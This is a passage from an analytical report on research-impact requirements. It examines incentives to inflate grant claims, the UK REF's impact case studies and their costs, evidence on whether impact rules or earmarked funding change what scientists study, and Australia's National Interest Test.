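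The example assumes that reviewers can't recognise a far-fetched use, which Byrne would dispute. Reviewers who know the practical field well could mark such claims down, which would make exaggerating risky. But a chemist may be able to judge whether a reaction will work without knowing whether any factory would want it.

### What a later check would change

Suppose the funder now checks grants afterwards and denies future money to researchers who inflated their claims. An applicant compares the grant she would gain by inflating with the funding she might lose. If the funder checks half its grants and offenders lose one later grant of the same size, she still does better by inflating, because she gains one grant and loses half of one on average. If the funder checks every grant and offenders lose two, she does better by being honest.

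Few public funders have come close to that. STFC rarely followed up on its grants, and NSF relies on researchers' own reports.

A lasting relationship with a funder can have a similar effect without formal audits. The Australian soil scientist said that companies in her industry paid for her work and wanted an immediate effect, so impact mattered both for meeting her contracts and for "how you might be funded in the future". A company disappointed by her advice can hire somebody else next time. But the relationship isn't the only thing that discourages her from exaggerating, because her work has obvious uses and she has less need to exaggerate than a pure mathematician. Such a relationship also has less influence on a researcher who is about to retire or never expects to apply to that funder again.

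The funder has to be careful about what it punishes. An honest applicant may say that a project has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a treatment. If the funder treats the likely failure as a broken promise, applicants will propose only safe, minor benefits. It would be fairer to check things that researchers control, such as whether they held the meetings they promised. A funder could also ask for probabilities and compare them with results over many grants, although for medical research that might take decades.

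### Optimism is not the same as lying

Some of Chubb's interviewees rejected the charge of dishonesty. The soil scientist thought that a researcher in the arts or pure mathematics could tell "a good story" about how the work might fit into a bigger picture, which took imagination but was "not telling lies". Millar and colleagues call the grant application "inherently promissory". A statement that research could lead to a treatment may be true even if a treatment is unlikely, and an experienced reviewer will allow for some optimism.

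This is a fair defence of many applicants, though not of the professor who would not have believed the claim. But it doesn't help reviewers choose between proposals. In the example, they face 40 identical impact scores whether the 30 applicants were lying or hopeful. The convention also penalises newcomers who take the question literally and give a modest answer.

A better defence is that writing the statement can be useful even if reviewers learn nothing from it. A British computer science professor said the requirement "forces people to think" about the end result while writing the proposal. A biologist doubted anyone could necessarily predict where impacts would come from, but thought researchers "have to look for them". If such thinking leads a scientist to call a possible user before designing an experiment, the requirement has influenced the research.

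The evidence for this benefit is also testimony, and the benefit depends on applicants doing the thinking themselves. An applicant can ask a chatbot for two pages on impact and submit them without having thought about who might use the results. Another may spend an afternoon with the same chatbot and discover a group of users she had never considered. Their statements could look much the same, so a funder that wants to encourage this kind of thinking would have to talk to the applicants.

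## How well does the UK's retrospective assessment of impact work?

In the REF, universities submit case studies to show that their research has already benefited people outside academia. The panels seem to distinguish reasonably well between a documented benefit and a list of talks and meetings. But the case studies can't show what British research achieves on average, because universities submit only their best examples. Nobody appears to have tested how accurately the scores measure impact.

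### What a case study contains

An impact case study is a few pages long. Its author summarises the impact, describes the research behind it and lists the main publications. The longest part explains who benefited, how the research reached them and how much difference it made. The author also names sources outside the university that could confirm the claims, such as a government report or a hospital manager.

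The rules for the current round (REF 2029, 2025) count any effect, change or benefit outside academia as impact, including harm that the research prevented, but exclude contributions to other scientists' work. The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", which means that without it the impact would have been much smaller or would not have happened. If the panel decides that the research made no such contribution, it leaves the case unclassified, the lowest result.

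The assessment also sets time limits. Suppose a chemist at Leeds published a new way of cleaning water in 2009, and a company began selling filters that use it in 2023. Even if the chemist has since moved to Bristol, Leeds can claim the benefits up to July 2028, but not the sales the company expects in 2030. The research must date from 2008 or later, so Leeds could claim nothing if she had published in 2005 and done no further work on it. Health research takes about 17 years to produce benefits, which would only just fit within this window.

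In 2014 and 2021 the research also had to reach a quality threshold of two stars, meaning that experts would recognise it internationally for its originality, significance and rigour. The funding bodies have dropped this threshold for 2029 because they thought it was burdensome and excluded valuable local research. The change makes sense if the aim is to reward benefits, since a simple survey can help a council more than a brilliant theory can. But a mediocre study that persuaded a ministry to adopt a bad policy could now qualify for assessment more easily.

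| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Quality threshold for the research | 2* | 2* | None, but it must count as research |
| When the impact had to occur | January 2008 to July 2013 | August 2013 to July 2020, with an optional extension to December 2020 | August 2020 to July 2028 |
| Maximum length | Four pages | Five pages | 2,200 words |

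### From scores to money

In each subject area, a panel of academics and research users judges the cases on their reach and significance. Reach is how widely the benefit spread among the people it could have helped, and significance is how much it mattered to them. The panel gives each case between one star, for impact that is "recognised but modest", and four stars, for "outstanding" impact. The REF publishes the spread of scores for each department but not the scores of individual cases.

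A few case studies can strongly affect a department's result. Under the 2029 rules, a department with 35 researchers submits three. Impact counts for a quarter of the assessment, so each case study determines about a twelfth of the department's result. A department with fewer than ten researchers may submit only one, in which case a quarter of its result depends on one short text. According to the University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework*, research outputs such as articles and books count for another 55%, and strategy, people and research environment for the remaining 20%.

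The funding bodies then put the results into their formulas. In England, the formula pays four times as much for 4* work as for 3* work, and nothing for work rated lower. The 2014 case studies were to determine about £1.6 billion of public funding over five years, according to King's College London and Digital Science's *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (2015). That averages about £230,000 per submitted case.

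### What the case studies show

King's College London and Digital Science, a software company, analysed 6,679 of the 6,975 case studies from 2014, leaving out those with confidential material. They used software to find groups of words that often occurred together and sorted the cases into 60 topics. They also read more than 1,000 cases to answer particular questions.

Influence on public policy and parliamentary debate was the most common kind of impact. Other cases described same-day tuberculosis tests that saved patients in Malawi money, and wheelchair research that helped Paralympic athletes go faster. Smaller institutions contributed more than their size would suggest to topics such as sport and regional innovation. Every broad field had benefits to report, and the subject area with the fewest cases supplied 51.

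The analysts' best-known figure, 3,709 "unique pathways to impact", is a count of combinations of categories, not of the routes by which research reaches the public. The analysts classified each case by its field of research, the REF panel that assessed it and the topic of its impact, and counted each different combination as a pathway. With 149 fields, 36 panels and 60 topics, a large number was likely. The figure shows that British research is varied, but is little help in understanding how any of it came to be useful.

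Panels rated 84% of the 2014 cases at 3* or 4*, but universities had chosen those cases to score well.

Work on the 2021 cases has concentrated on their language. *Hype and the manufacture of impact in REF submissions* (Hyland and Jiang, 2025) examined 6,361 of them and found promotional wording throughout. Hyland and Jiang had earlier searched 800 of the 2014 cases for 400 promotional terms, and they told Social Science Space (2023) that the terms were significantly more common there than in research articles. Some of that difference is to be expected, since a case study has to argue that something good happened and a research article usually doesn't. Counting promotional terms also doesn't show whether the panels believed the claims.

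### Why there is no average return

When the funding bodies commissioned the analysis of the 2014 case studies, they asked whether it could estimate an overall return on investment. King's College London and Digital Science found many figures in the case studies but could not combine them, because the case studies used different units, periods and assumptions. For example, one university might report a company's sales over ten years, while another might report the lives a treatment saved in a single year. For the 2029 assessment, the funding bodies strongly encourage universities to present their figures in a standard way.

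Standard figures would make cases easier to compare, but nobody could calculate the average return from them. Under REF 2029, universities are meant to choose their "strongest examples", which need not represent the department's research as a whole, so the projects that led nowhere are missing.

Suppose a university runs 100 projects that cost £1 million each. Ten produce benefits worth £5 million each and the other 90 produce nothing. The university submits the ten successes as case studies, and a reader sees £50 million of benefits from £10 million of research, or £5 for every pound. But the university spent £100 million, so its research returned 50p for every pound. A second university with the same ten successes and only ten failures would submit identical case studies, although its research returned £2.50 for every pound.

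The cases leave out successes as well. A department can't submit more than its quota, and *Preparing impact submissions for REF 2014* (Manville, Morgan Jones and colleagues, 2015), an evaluation for the funding bodies, reports that some universities held back cases in 2014 because they weren't sure the panels would accept them. Other benefits appear twice, since the 2014 set contained about 100 pairs of nearly identical cases, mostly from two departments or two universities that shared the credit. The sum of all the claims could therefore be higher or lower than the actual benefits of British research.

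A funder could estimate the average impact of its grants much better by following up every grant in a random sample of its old ones. The 2029 rules will help a little, because universities must identify the outside grants that paid for the research in each case study, so funders will see which of their grants led to one. They won't know what happened to the rest, since a grant may be missing because the project failed or because the university had a stronger case study to submit.

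REF 2029 (2026) told universities in a presentation that one purpose of the exercise is to provide "accountability for public funds". The case studies give taxpayers thousands of specific, checkable examples of what research has done, which is more than NSF's award abstracts offer. But they can't show whether the money was well spent overall.

### What panels reward

The best evidence on what panels reward comes from Reichard, Reed and colleagues (2020), in *Writing impact case studies*. They worked out the scores of some cases from 2014 by finding departments where every case had received the same mark. They then compared the content of 85 high-scoring cases, nearly all 4*, with 90 that scored 1* or 2*.

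| What the case study did | High-scoring | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Described benefits to specific groups, with evidence of reach and significance | 84% | 32% |
| Clearly linked the research to the impact | 97% | 50% |
| Gave generally high-quality corroborating evidence | 82% | 7% |
| Gave corroborating evidence that was vague or poorly linked to the claims | 11% | 71% |
| Used adjectives inappropriately to describe the impact | 20% | 38% |

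Low-scoring case studies typically described efforts to publicise the research without showing that anyone had benefited. Many NSF applicants satisfied the Broader Impacts criterion with such activities, but REF panels gave little credit for them. Among the case studies that claimed an influence on policy, 42% of the high-scoring ones also described the results of implementing the policy, compared with 17% of the low-scoring ones.

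The panels also seem to have resisted some extravagant claims. One low-scoring case claimed an economic impact "on a worldwide scale", worth billions of pounds, based on an unpublished report by the research team. Another claimed credit for a large company's product because it resembled the researchers' prototype.

These differences are large, but the comparison probably makes the panels look more discerning than they were. It leaves out the 3* cases, and telling the best from the worst is easier than telling 3* from 4*, the distinction that affects funding most. The people who coded the texts also apparently knew the scores, since one of their questions was what might explain a case's high or low score. That could have influenced their judgement of whether the evidence was "high-quality".

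### How much does good writing help?

A case study can be vague because its author writes badly or because the research had little impact. The panel sees the same text either way, so it is hard to separate the effect of the writing from that of real impact.

Reichard and colleagues also compared the language of 124 high-scoring and 93 low-scoring cases. The high-scoring cases were slightly easier to read, averaging 30.9 against 27.5 on a 100-point scale, though both groups were about as hard as graduate-level text. High-scoring cases also used words such as "because" and "so" more often to connect events. The researchers suggested that unwritten rules about style may have contributed to the scores.

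Reichard later played this down in *Rhetoric over substance* (2024), pointing out that only five of 47 features of evaluative language differed much between the two groups, and that some of those reflected what had happened rather than how the author described it. This is reassuring but doesn't settle the question, because a single feature could still strongly influence a panel. Even the word "because" is ambiguous evidence, since it is easier to use when the research really did cause something.

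About eighteen months before the 2014 deadline, Cardiff University gathered around a hundred senior staff and some outside research users for a two-day mock assessment of its draft impact cases. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe observed and took notes for *Selling 'impact'* (2016). Reviewers talked about style and structure more than almost anything else. One gave a case two stars because "the work is there", but judged that on presentation alone it deserved to be unclassified. Reviewers who wanted to check the quality of the underlying research often relied on the journal's reputation.

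For at least some reviewers, poor writing could lower a case's score below what its impact deserved. But Cardiff had asked them to help improve the drafts, which drew their attention to the writing. They were also guessing what the real panels would want, and they seem to have been too cautious. They worried that work confined to Wales would look parochial, although location didn't matter under the official rules. In the real results that Reichard and colleagues examined, high-scoring cases mentioned Wales at least as often as low-scoring ones. The Cardiff reviewers also distrusted public engagement, yet a case about the physicist Brian Cox's broadcasting did well in the REF.

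A simple way to properly test whether polished writing affects scores would be to give one panel a polished version of a case and another panel a plain version of the same case. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

### Would another panel have agreed?

Interviews with members of the real panels suggest that scores depended partly on who the panellists were. Gemma Derrick, whose 2018 book Reichard and colleagues summarise, argued that many panellists had little experience of judging impact and fell back on familiar signs of scientific excellence. She compared some of their shortcuts to "groupthink". In separate interviews that Reichard and colleagues also summarise, one panellist described impact as "literally so many words of persuasive narrative", and another admitted that panels were more likely to overlook intangible evidence than concrete evidence.

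To make its panels consistent, the REF had each subject panel send provisional scores to a main panel covering several subjects for comment. Panellists told Watermeyer (2020) that this gave them confidence in the results but also felt like surveillance. Watermeyer suggests that a score could reflect more than the merits of the case. A panellist who expects a senior colleague to question an unusual score may choose a safer one.

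The research institute RAND Europe evaluated both the universities' preparations and the panels' work, then published a favourable verdict titled *It Worked* (2015). The evidence supports that verdict in the sense that panels scored almost 7,000 cases by a method most people involved could accept, but it doesn't show that the scores were right. The funding bodies could have two panels score the same cases independently to find out how much the scores depended on the panel. Checking whether the scores were accurate would require investigating a sample of the impacts from scratch, which would be slow and expensive.

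### What it costs

The 2014 exercise cost about £246 million, almost four times as much as its 2008 predecessor, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2014 cost almost £250 million*, which reported an official review by the consultancy Technopolis. Universities bore more than £230 million of this, including £55 million for preparing the impact submissions and £19 million for panellists' time. Wired-Gov's *Understanding the costs of the REF* put the total at less than 1% of public research funding over the six-year period. The official estimate for the whole 2021 exercise was about £471 million.

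Manville and colleagues produced the £55 million estimate by scaling up figures from 20 institutions. The median case study cost about £7,500. Institutions that prepared 100 or more paid about £5,000 for each, while those with fewer paid about £8,600, so small universities bore a heavier burden. Each case study took about 30 days of work, compared with five in an earlier pilot, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2014*. Robert Bowman, a physicist at Queen's University Belfast, put the cost of the impact element at nearly £100 million. His figure included the full economic cost of staff time, which RAND's £55 million estimate did not.

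The £55 million was about 3% of the £1.6 billion that the case studies would distribute over five years, and Bowman's figure was about 6%. Those shares are small, but universities would have received the £1.6 billion anyway under some other formula. The £55 million paid for a different way of dividing it, the published case studies, and any change in how universities behaved. In a survey of 1,248 people who had led the writing of case studies, about one in eight saw no benefit in the exercise.

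Universities also hire professional writers because of these sums. With an average of £230,000 at stake, spending another £7,500 on a case pays for itself if it raises the expected funding by just over 3%. When every university does this, total funding doesn't change, and the writers' fees come out of it.

### Straight lines from messy histories

The strongest complaint about case studies is that they turn a complicated history into a simple story that leads from a paper to a benefit. Oancea (2024), in *Hard-to-assess research-impact nexuses in the humanities, arts, and social sciences*, calls this "artificial and instrumental re-storying". She argues that the format suits one researcher's breakthrough better than a group's gradual contributions. It also suits a new medical guideline better than an idea that slowly changes how officials think. Bandola-Gill and Smith (2021), in *Governing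 by narratives*, similarly describe the case studies as "restrictive storytelling".

Some of the evidence from panels supports this. Reichard and colleagues found that high-scoring cases often simplified the causal link between research and impact, and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. At Cardiff, reviewers marked authors down for leaving it unclear how much of an impact was theirs. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe thought this would encourage authors to play down their collaborators' contributions. Universities had kept few records before 2014, so authors often had to reconstruct the evidence years later.

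Defenders of the system can reply that a case study must explain how the research led to the benefit and name outside sources for its main claims. The REF team audits a proportion of cases, and a panel can ask for an audit of any case it doubts. The current rules also allow for an indirect path from research to impact, and require authors to acknowledge other important research that contributed.

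The reply is a convincing defence against invention but a much weaker one against selective accounts. Suppose a geographer publishes a model of river flooding and presents it to the Environment Agency, and the agency adopts new flood maps two years later. The case study describes these three events in order and cites a letter from an official who found the model useful. An auditor contacts the official, who confirms all of it.

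But the agency may already have been testing a rival model from a private company. A disastrous flood the previous winter may have forced the minister to promise new maps whatever the geographer did. The rules require the author to mention other key research, but the author need not mention the flood. Whether the research made a "distinct and material contribution" depends on whether the agency would have drawn worse maps without the geographer's model. The official's letter can show that the agency used the model without showing that.

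The university also chooses which official to ask. Panels normally judge the case from the text alone, since the corroborating sources are only for audits. To get the fuller history, an assessor could start with the flood maps and ask several people at the agency what had shaped them, before mentioning the geographer. That would take far longer than reading a 2,200-word text, but would be feasible for a small random sample of cases.

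## Did impact requirements change what scientists studied?

Impact requirements have probably changed how scientists describe and publicise their research more than which questions they study. In interviews, some academics say they have redirected their work towards impact or would do so. The best measurements come from funders that set money aside for chosen topics, which is a much stronger incentive than requiring an impact statement, and even those funders changed what individual scientists studied only slightly.

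### Four changes that look alike

A biologist who studies how bacteria exchange genes could respond in several ways if her funder began to ask how its grants benefit society. She could switch topics and study how antibiotic resistance spreads through hospital drains. She could run the experiments she had already planned but call them research on antibiotic resistance. Or she could leave the research alone and add some outreach, such as a yearly talk to nurses. If she does nothing, she may lose her grant to a hospital microbiologist who already works on resistance, which would change the mix of research the funder supports even though neither scientist had changed topics.

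If a funder counted mentions of "antibiotic resistance" in its award abstracts, the count would probably rise whether a scientist switched to that topic, relabeled her existing work, or lost her grant to a microbiologist who already studied resistance. Only in the first case did the impact requirement change what a scientist studied. Funding the microbiologist instead may still serve the funder's purpose if the microbiologist could not otherwise have done the work. If a hospital charity would have paid for it anyway, the requirement mostly changed who paid.

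| Change | What would show it |
|---|---|
| New topic | A scientist's experiments and papers move further than those of similar scientists who did not face the rule |
| New label | Proposals change, but the methods, data and papers that follow stay much the same |
| Extra outreach | Researchers spend more time and money on people outside academia, while their research stays the same |
| Different applicants or winners | Each scientist's work stays the same, but a different mix of people applies or wins |

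These tests require records of scientists' work from before the rule, and records of scientists who were denied funding or never applied. Most studies of NSF have used award abstracts, which contain neither.

### What researchers say

Some of the British and Australian academics Chubb interviewed said they would reorient their work to suit the demand for impact, often at the expense of quality. Many also thought the rules favoured certain types of research and feared that some disciplines would lose funding. These were largely predictions, and Chubb did not follow the interviewees' later research to see whether they came true.

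Other interviewees had no need to change. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2017), an article by the interviewers, describes reactions ranging from distrust to excitement and quotes a politics lecturer who called such work "where my heart lies". An impact requirement may help this lecturer win money or promotion, but it didn't prompt the choice of topic, which the lecturer had already made.

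Younger researchers might be easier to influence because they have invested less in a speciality. For *Impact Agenda and Practices of Inclusion and Reward for Early Career Researchers*, Djerasimovic and Barke (2026) interviewed 12 people in the social sciences and humanities who had helped write top-rated REF case studies early in their careers. Most described impact as work they did on top of everything else. One said researchers who wanted impact had "to accept higher workloads", and another felt forced to choose between becoming "the impact person" and "the publication person". Several said articles and books still mattered much more for promotion.

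These accounts are mostly consistent with researchers doing more outreach rather than changing what they studied, but there are exceptions. A humanities researcher said that meetings with people outside academia "help you work out the 'so what' of your research". Such meetings could affect which question a researcher asks next. A social scientist trained in economics had noticed openings for research useful to policymakers and built a career on them. Two of the 12 had left academia, and one of them was certain of having more impact outside it.

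Djerasimovic and Barke invited 46 authors to interviews, all of whom had produced outstanding impact by the REF's standards. The interviews therefore can't show how many young researchers ignored the REF, or tried to respond to it and gave up. They also covered careers and did not compare what people studied before and after the REF.

Comparing countries is one way to separate the effect of a rule from the habits of a discipline. In *Academic identity at the intersection of global scientific communities*, Balaban and de Jong interviewed 16 mid-career philosophers and anthropologists in Britain and the Netherlands. Both countries assess university research nationally, but the Dutch assessment produces no rankings and does not determine funding. Balaban and de Jong concluded that national policy shaped attitudes to impact more than discipline did. They found that pressure to produce impact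 either provoked outright opposition or led academics to a much narrower range of impact activities.

If they are right, a strict rule makes academics engage with the public in more similar ways, because everyone learns what the assessors reward. But the 16 interviews average only four per discipline in each country, so a few unusual people could account for the difference. The finding is also about how academics engage with society, which can change while their research stays the same.

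Academics often engage with people outside universities without being required to. A recent survey of more than 4,000 German professors, cited by Djerasimovic and Barke, found that such engagement was an important part of their academic identity, although Germany has no strong impact requirement. A British survey that found the same enthusiasm would therefore be poor evidence that the REF had caused it.

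### What it costs to move a scientist

Governments usually can't tell university scientists what to study. They have to change scientists' incentives instead, as *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) explains. The most direct way is to earmark money. The NIH, for example, issues "requests for applications", which are one-off competitions for research on a particular disease, population or method. It also runs larger open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics.

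In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used hundreds of these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. He measured how closely the scientific terms in each scientist's earlier papers matched the objectives of each request. He then estimated how this match, the money on offer and the likely competition affected the scientist's chance of applying. From these estimates he could calculate how much more money a request further from a scientist's existing work would have to offer to attract her as strongly as a closer one.

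In the paper's 2018 version, moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation (a common unit for how much something varies) took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers called this shift "a qualitatively small difference". A summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) illustrates a small shift with a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. The published paper's abstract gives no dollar figure, but it still concludes that working on "marginally different topics" takes a substantial amount of money.

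Scientists mostly applied when a request was already close to their work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money also mattered, but much less.

So when the NIH earmarks money for a topic, much of the change in its portfolio comes from attracting scientists who already work on similar topics. This can still be a good use of money. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. A funder that wants more research on a neglected disease may not care whether its grants led anyone to change fields, as long as the research gets done.

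The dollar figure depends on a model of why scientists apply, and they may avoid a distant topic for reasons other than the effort of learning it, such as fear of losing to specialists. Myers allowed for competition, and ACSH reports that scientists treated one additional competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 of an award. Myers's estimates also come from medical research in the 2000s, where changing topics may require new animals, equipment and staff.

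The effort of learning a new topic also matters in other fields. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) modelled how high-energy physicists changed topics as their field's priorities shifted. The overall pattern was close to the one that would have required the least new learning across the field.

### Applicants who lost moved as far as those who won

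Scientists can apply for a targeted grant without changing their research. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) followed what scientists published after 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how similar in meaning each scientist's papers were to the text of the call. They compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists in Sweden who could have applied but didn't, matching them partly on how close their work had been to the call in each of the previous five years.

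| Comparison over the five years after the call | Extra movement towards the call's topic |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 12.3% of a standard deviation |
| Losing applicants against non-applicants | 11.6% of a standard deviation |
| Winners against losing applicants | No statistically significant difference |

Applicants moved a little towards the topic, but surprisingly, losers moved about as much as winners. Winners did not publish significantly more papers than losers, so extra papers on other topics were not masking a shift in their research. Young men who won may even have moved away from the topic relative to young men who lost, but that result was only weakly significant and came from a search through many subgroups.

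Mancuso and Broström think that preparing an application gave scientists new ideas and contacts, and that those who were turned down pursued the ideas with other funding. Scientists may also have applied because they had already begun to shift their research. Matching on past publications only partly guards against this, since a paper can appear years after the work starts. Mancuso and Broström accept that this may explain some of the shift but doubt that it explains much.

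If they are right about the effect of applying, this is the best quantitative support for the idea that writing about impact can change research even when reviewers ignore it. But the Swedish applicants had to do much more than write an impact statement. To compete for funding, they had to design a whole project around somebody else's topic, often with new colleagues. For an impact statement, an applicant can write two pages in an afternoon about who might benefit from an existing project.

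The earlier American results differed somewhat. Mancuso and Broström report that in Myers's data winners did move closer to the topic than losers, but the difference faded within about five years. ACSH reports that many winners went back to their main interests once the award ended. A funder that wants a lasting change of direction would therefore probably have to keep paying for it.

### Did European projects change more than the papers?

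The best way to detect whether scientists have only relabeled their work is to compare their proposals with the papers that result. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) did this for 26,510 health projects in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*. The European Union had been trying to move its collaborative health research closer to patients and health services by issuing calls on topics it had chosen. The researchers used software to sort project descriptions and publications by type, from laboratory biology to health policy, and compared projects from 2008 to 2014 with those from 2015 to 2021.

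The mix of projects changed a great deal between the two EU programmes. In the earlier one, projects were spread fairly evenly across most types of research. In the later one, more than a third were about health management and policy, and fewer than 5% were basic biomedical research. Over the same period, basic research stayed above 80% of life-science projects at the European Research Council, which lets scientists choose their topics. The share of basic research fell only from 72% to 67% in one of the NIH's collaborative programmes, which also relied on scientists' own proposals.

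The publications also moved towards patients, populations and policy, but much less, and basic biomedical research remained a large part of what the EU's projects published. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that the research results only partly reflected the EU's priorities.

Some of this gap could exist because applicants described the same research in new terms. Proposals are strategic documents, as Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues point out, and an applicant who answers a call about health services has good reason to emphasize health services. But the gap could also appear if every project did exactly what it promised. A large project described as health services research might include a laboratory that publishes ten biology papers and a team of hospital managers that produces one set of guidelines. Most of the project's papers would then be about biology.

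The software also adds some uncertainty, since its classifications matched experts' on 82% of project descriptions and 95% of publications. Because the comparison is between whole programmes, it can't show whether individual biologists took up policy research or the EU instead funded people who already did it. The earmarked calls clearly changed what the EU funded, but they changed the mix of published research less than the project descriptions suggest.

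### Why a paragraph moves topics less than earmarked money

Earmarked funding restricts scientists to certain topics, so anyone who wants a grant from a malaria programme has to propose something about malaria. An impact requirement lets scientists propose any topic if they can plausibly explain its benefits. Relabelling their work or visiting a school takes far less effort than adopting a new laboratory method, and we should expect most scientists to choose the easiest response that reviewers will accept.

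If an extra $1 million a year is a fourfold increase, the original grant was worth about $330,000 a year. A scientist with a 20% chance of winning it can expect $66,000 a year on average. If a more useful topic earns her better marks for impact and raises her chance to 22%, her expected funding rises by $6,600 a year. If the award grows by $1 million a year and her chance stays at 20%, her expected funding rises by $200,000 a year. On this rough calculation, the earmarked money is about thirty times as strong an incentive as the impact marks, and by Myers's estimate even that would change the direction of her research only slightly.

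The two-point rise is an invented figure. The rise would be larger at a funder that scored impact separately and gave that score substantial weight. On an NSF panel that treated Broader Impacts as pass or fail, it would be close to zero, because a scientist who already passes gains nothing by choosing a more useful topic.

The calculation also assumes that the scientist is established. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has little to unlearn, so a small incentive might decide between two equally interesting projects. If impact requirements work this way, their effect would build up over decades as older scientists retire, and studies that follow established researchers for five years would miss it. To detect it, a study would have to compare the first topics of students who entered similar fields under different rules.

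### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 the US Congress imposed a much harsher test than an impact statement. The Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of the defence procurement law for the 1970 fiscal year, limited that year's Pentagon research money to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", according to a review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* (1970).

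The Pentagon took the rule seriously. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard promised Mansfield that the Pentagon would end projects that failed the test, Physics Today reported. Packard had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the marginal cases. The Academy did not want to review projects for military relevance rather than scientific merit, at least until the Pentagon had acted.

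The Pentagon went further than the law required. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* found that it was using the test to stop some projects funded with money left over from earlier years. The House Armed Services Committee warned that the "seemingly innocuous provision" was "fraught with danger". In May 1970 the House voted to drop the restriction for the following year, but Mansfield and others hoped to restore it.

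We know the rule disqualified some projects because GAO auditors asked what was happening to the government-owned equipment in them. But a count of disqualified projects would not show how much research the rule stopped. A physicist who lost her navy grant might have abandoned the work, which would be a real loss of research, or she might have taken the same project to NSF. Another physicist who saw the rule coming might have kept her grant by describing her study of radio waves as a contribution to radar.

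To tell these apart, a historian would have to track the scientists as well as the grants. The Pentagon's files might show a project ending in 1970 when the same experiments continued with civilian funding. The files would also omit researchers who stopped applying to the Pentagon because they expected rejection.

A related rule shows how easily a relevance test can exclude almost nothing. A later law, also in a section numbered 203, covered research that defence companies chose themselves and charged partly to the government. It required only a "potential" military relationship. Auditors warned that practically any project could meet this test, and cited accepted projects that companies had undertaken mainly for nondefence purposes. The problem led the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask for a second review, published as GAO's *Payments For Independent Research And Development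 And Bid And Proposal Costs*.

The wording of the two rules helps explain the difference. Officials could use "direct and apparent" to reject a project whose military use was remote, but "potential" gave them hardly any grounds to do so, since almost any research might have a military use one day. Most impact statements are closer to the "potential" rule, because applicants are asked to describe benefits that might follow.

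### How far a causal claim is justified

There is good evidence that earmarked calls change which research a funder supports. In Europe, the programme with earmarked calls changed sharply, while programmes without them changed little. The evidence that such calls change what individual scientists study is weaker, and the effects were small in Sweden and temporary in the United States.

For impact statements, the only evidence is researchers' testimony. It shows that some felt pressure to reorient their work and that a few built careers around the needs of people outside academia, but not that the statements redirected the research of a whole country or discipline. Scientists' interests, technology, and the priorities of governments and charities were also changing at the time, and none of these studies compared the topics of similar scientists who did and didn't have to write impact statements.

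## What happened in Australia and the European Union?

Australia and the European Union gave impact more weight in funding decisions than NSF or the British research councils did. In Australia, the education minister could refuse a grant that experts had recommended, and ministers did so 32 times between 2004 and 2021. In the EU's main programmes for collaborative research, impact counts for a third of a proposal's marks. There is little evidence that either rule led to more useful research.

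### Australia's National Interest Test

The Australian Research Council (ARC) funds university research outside medicine. Between 2004 and 2024 it received more than 126,000 applications and funded over 29,000 projects, according to its *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026). For most of that time, academic experts assessed the proposals, the ARC's chief executive recommended the best, and the education minister made the final decision.

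Applicants already had to write a section on "benefit and impact". In October 2018 it emerged that Simon Birmingham, a former education minister, had vetoed 11 humanities projects. The PIE News (2018) reported that the new minister, Dan Tehan, had promised to tell applicants when a minister rejected their project, but would also make applicants better explain how their projects would benefit Australia. A month later he replaced the benefit section with a National Interest Test. Edith Cowan University's *Australian Research Council National Interest Test Statement* says the test was meant to help the community understand that public spending on research was worthwhile.

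Applicants had to state in plain English what economic, commercial, environmental, social or cultural benefits their research might bring to Australians. An art historian studying cultural diplomacy, for example, had to say what people outside universities would gain, such as advice for embassies planning exhibitions, and not just how the work would improve theories of cultural identity.

AAANZ, an association of art historians, called the test redundant in *ARC Discovery Projects and the National Interest Test* because applicants already had to show how their research would benefit Australia. That was a fair description of the question, but the test also introduced a requirement that the ARC's chief executive be satisfied with each statement before sending a project to the minister. Deakin University's *ARC funding* warned applicants that the ARC would not recommend a project if its statement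 failed.

### Hundreds of rewrites

In September 2022 the Australian Senate forced the ARC to reveal how often it had sent statements back. The chief executive had asked for changes to 322 applications, or 13% of those that had reached that stage in the programmes covered. The Australian Greens, who wanted to abolish the test, published the ARC's own figures in *ARC documents reveal CEO meddling in hundreds of research applications* (2022).

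About 200 of the 322 applicants had to rewrite their statements more than once. The ARC returned 153 of 1,335 applications in the main scheme for early-career researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *National interest test forces hundreds of grant rewrites* (2022). It returned ten of 27 in the scheme for Indigenous researchers, nearly three times the average rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 27 applications, but the figures don't show what was wrong with the statements.

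Critics blamed the rewriting for delays of up to ten weeks in funding decisions. A junior researcher on a short contract might have had to look for another job in that time. The rewriting may have given the ARC clearer summaries. But the data cover rewrites and not rejections, so they can't show whether the test changed who won grants.

In 2022 a new education minister, Jason Clare, kept the test but told the ARC to make it clearer and simpler. From December, a senior manager at each university had to certify that the statement explained the benefit simply. Peer assessors would also use the statement when they judged the project's benefit and impact, according to the Australian Research Council's *Simpler National Interest Test (NIT) statement will help researchers* (2022).

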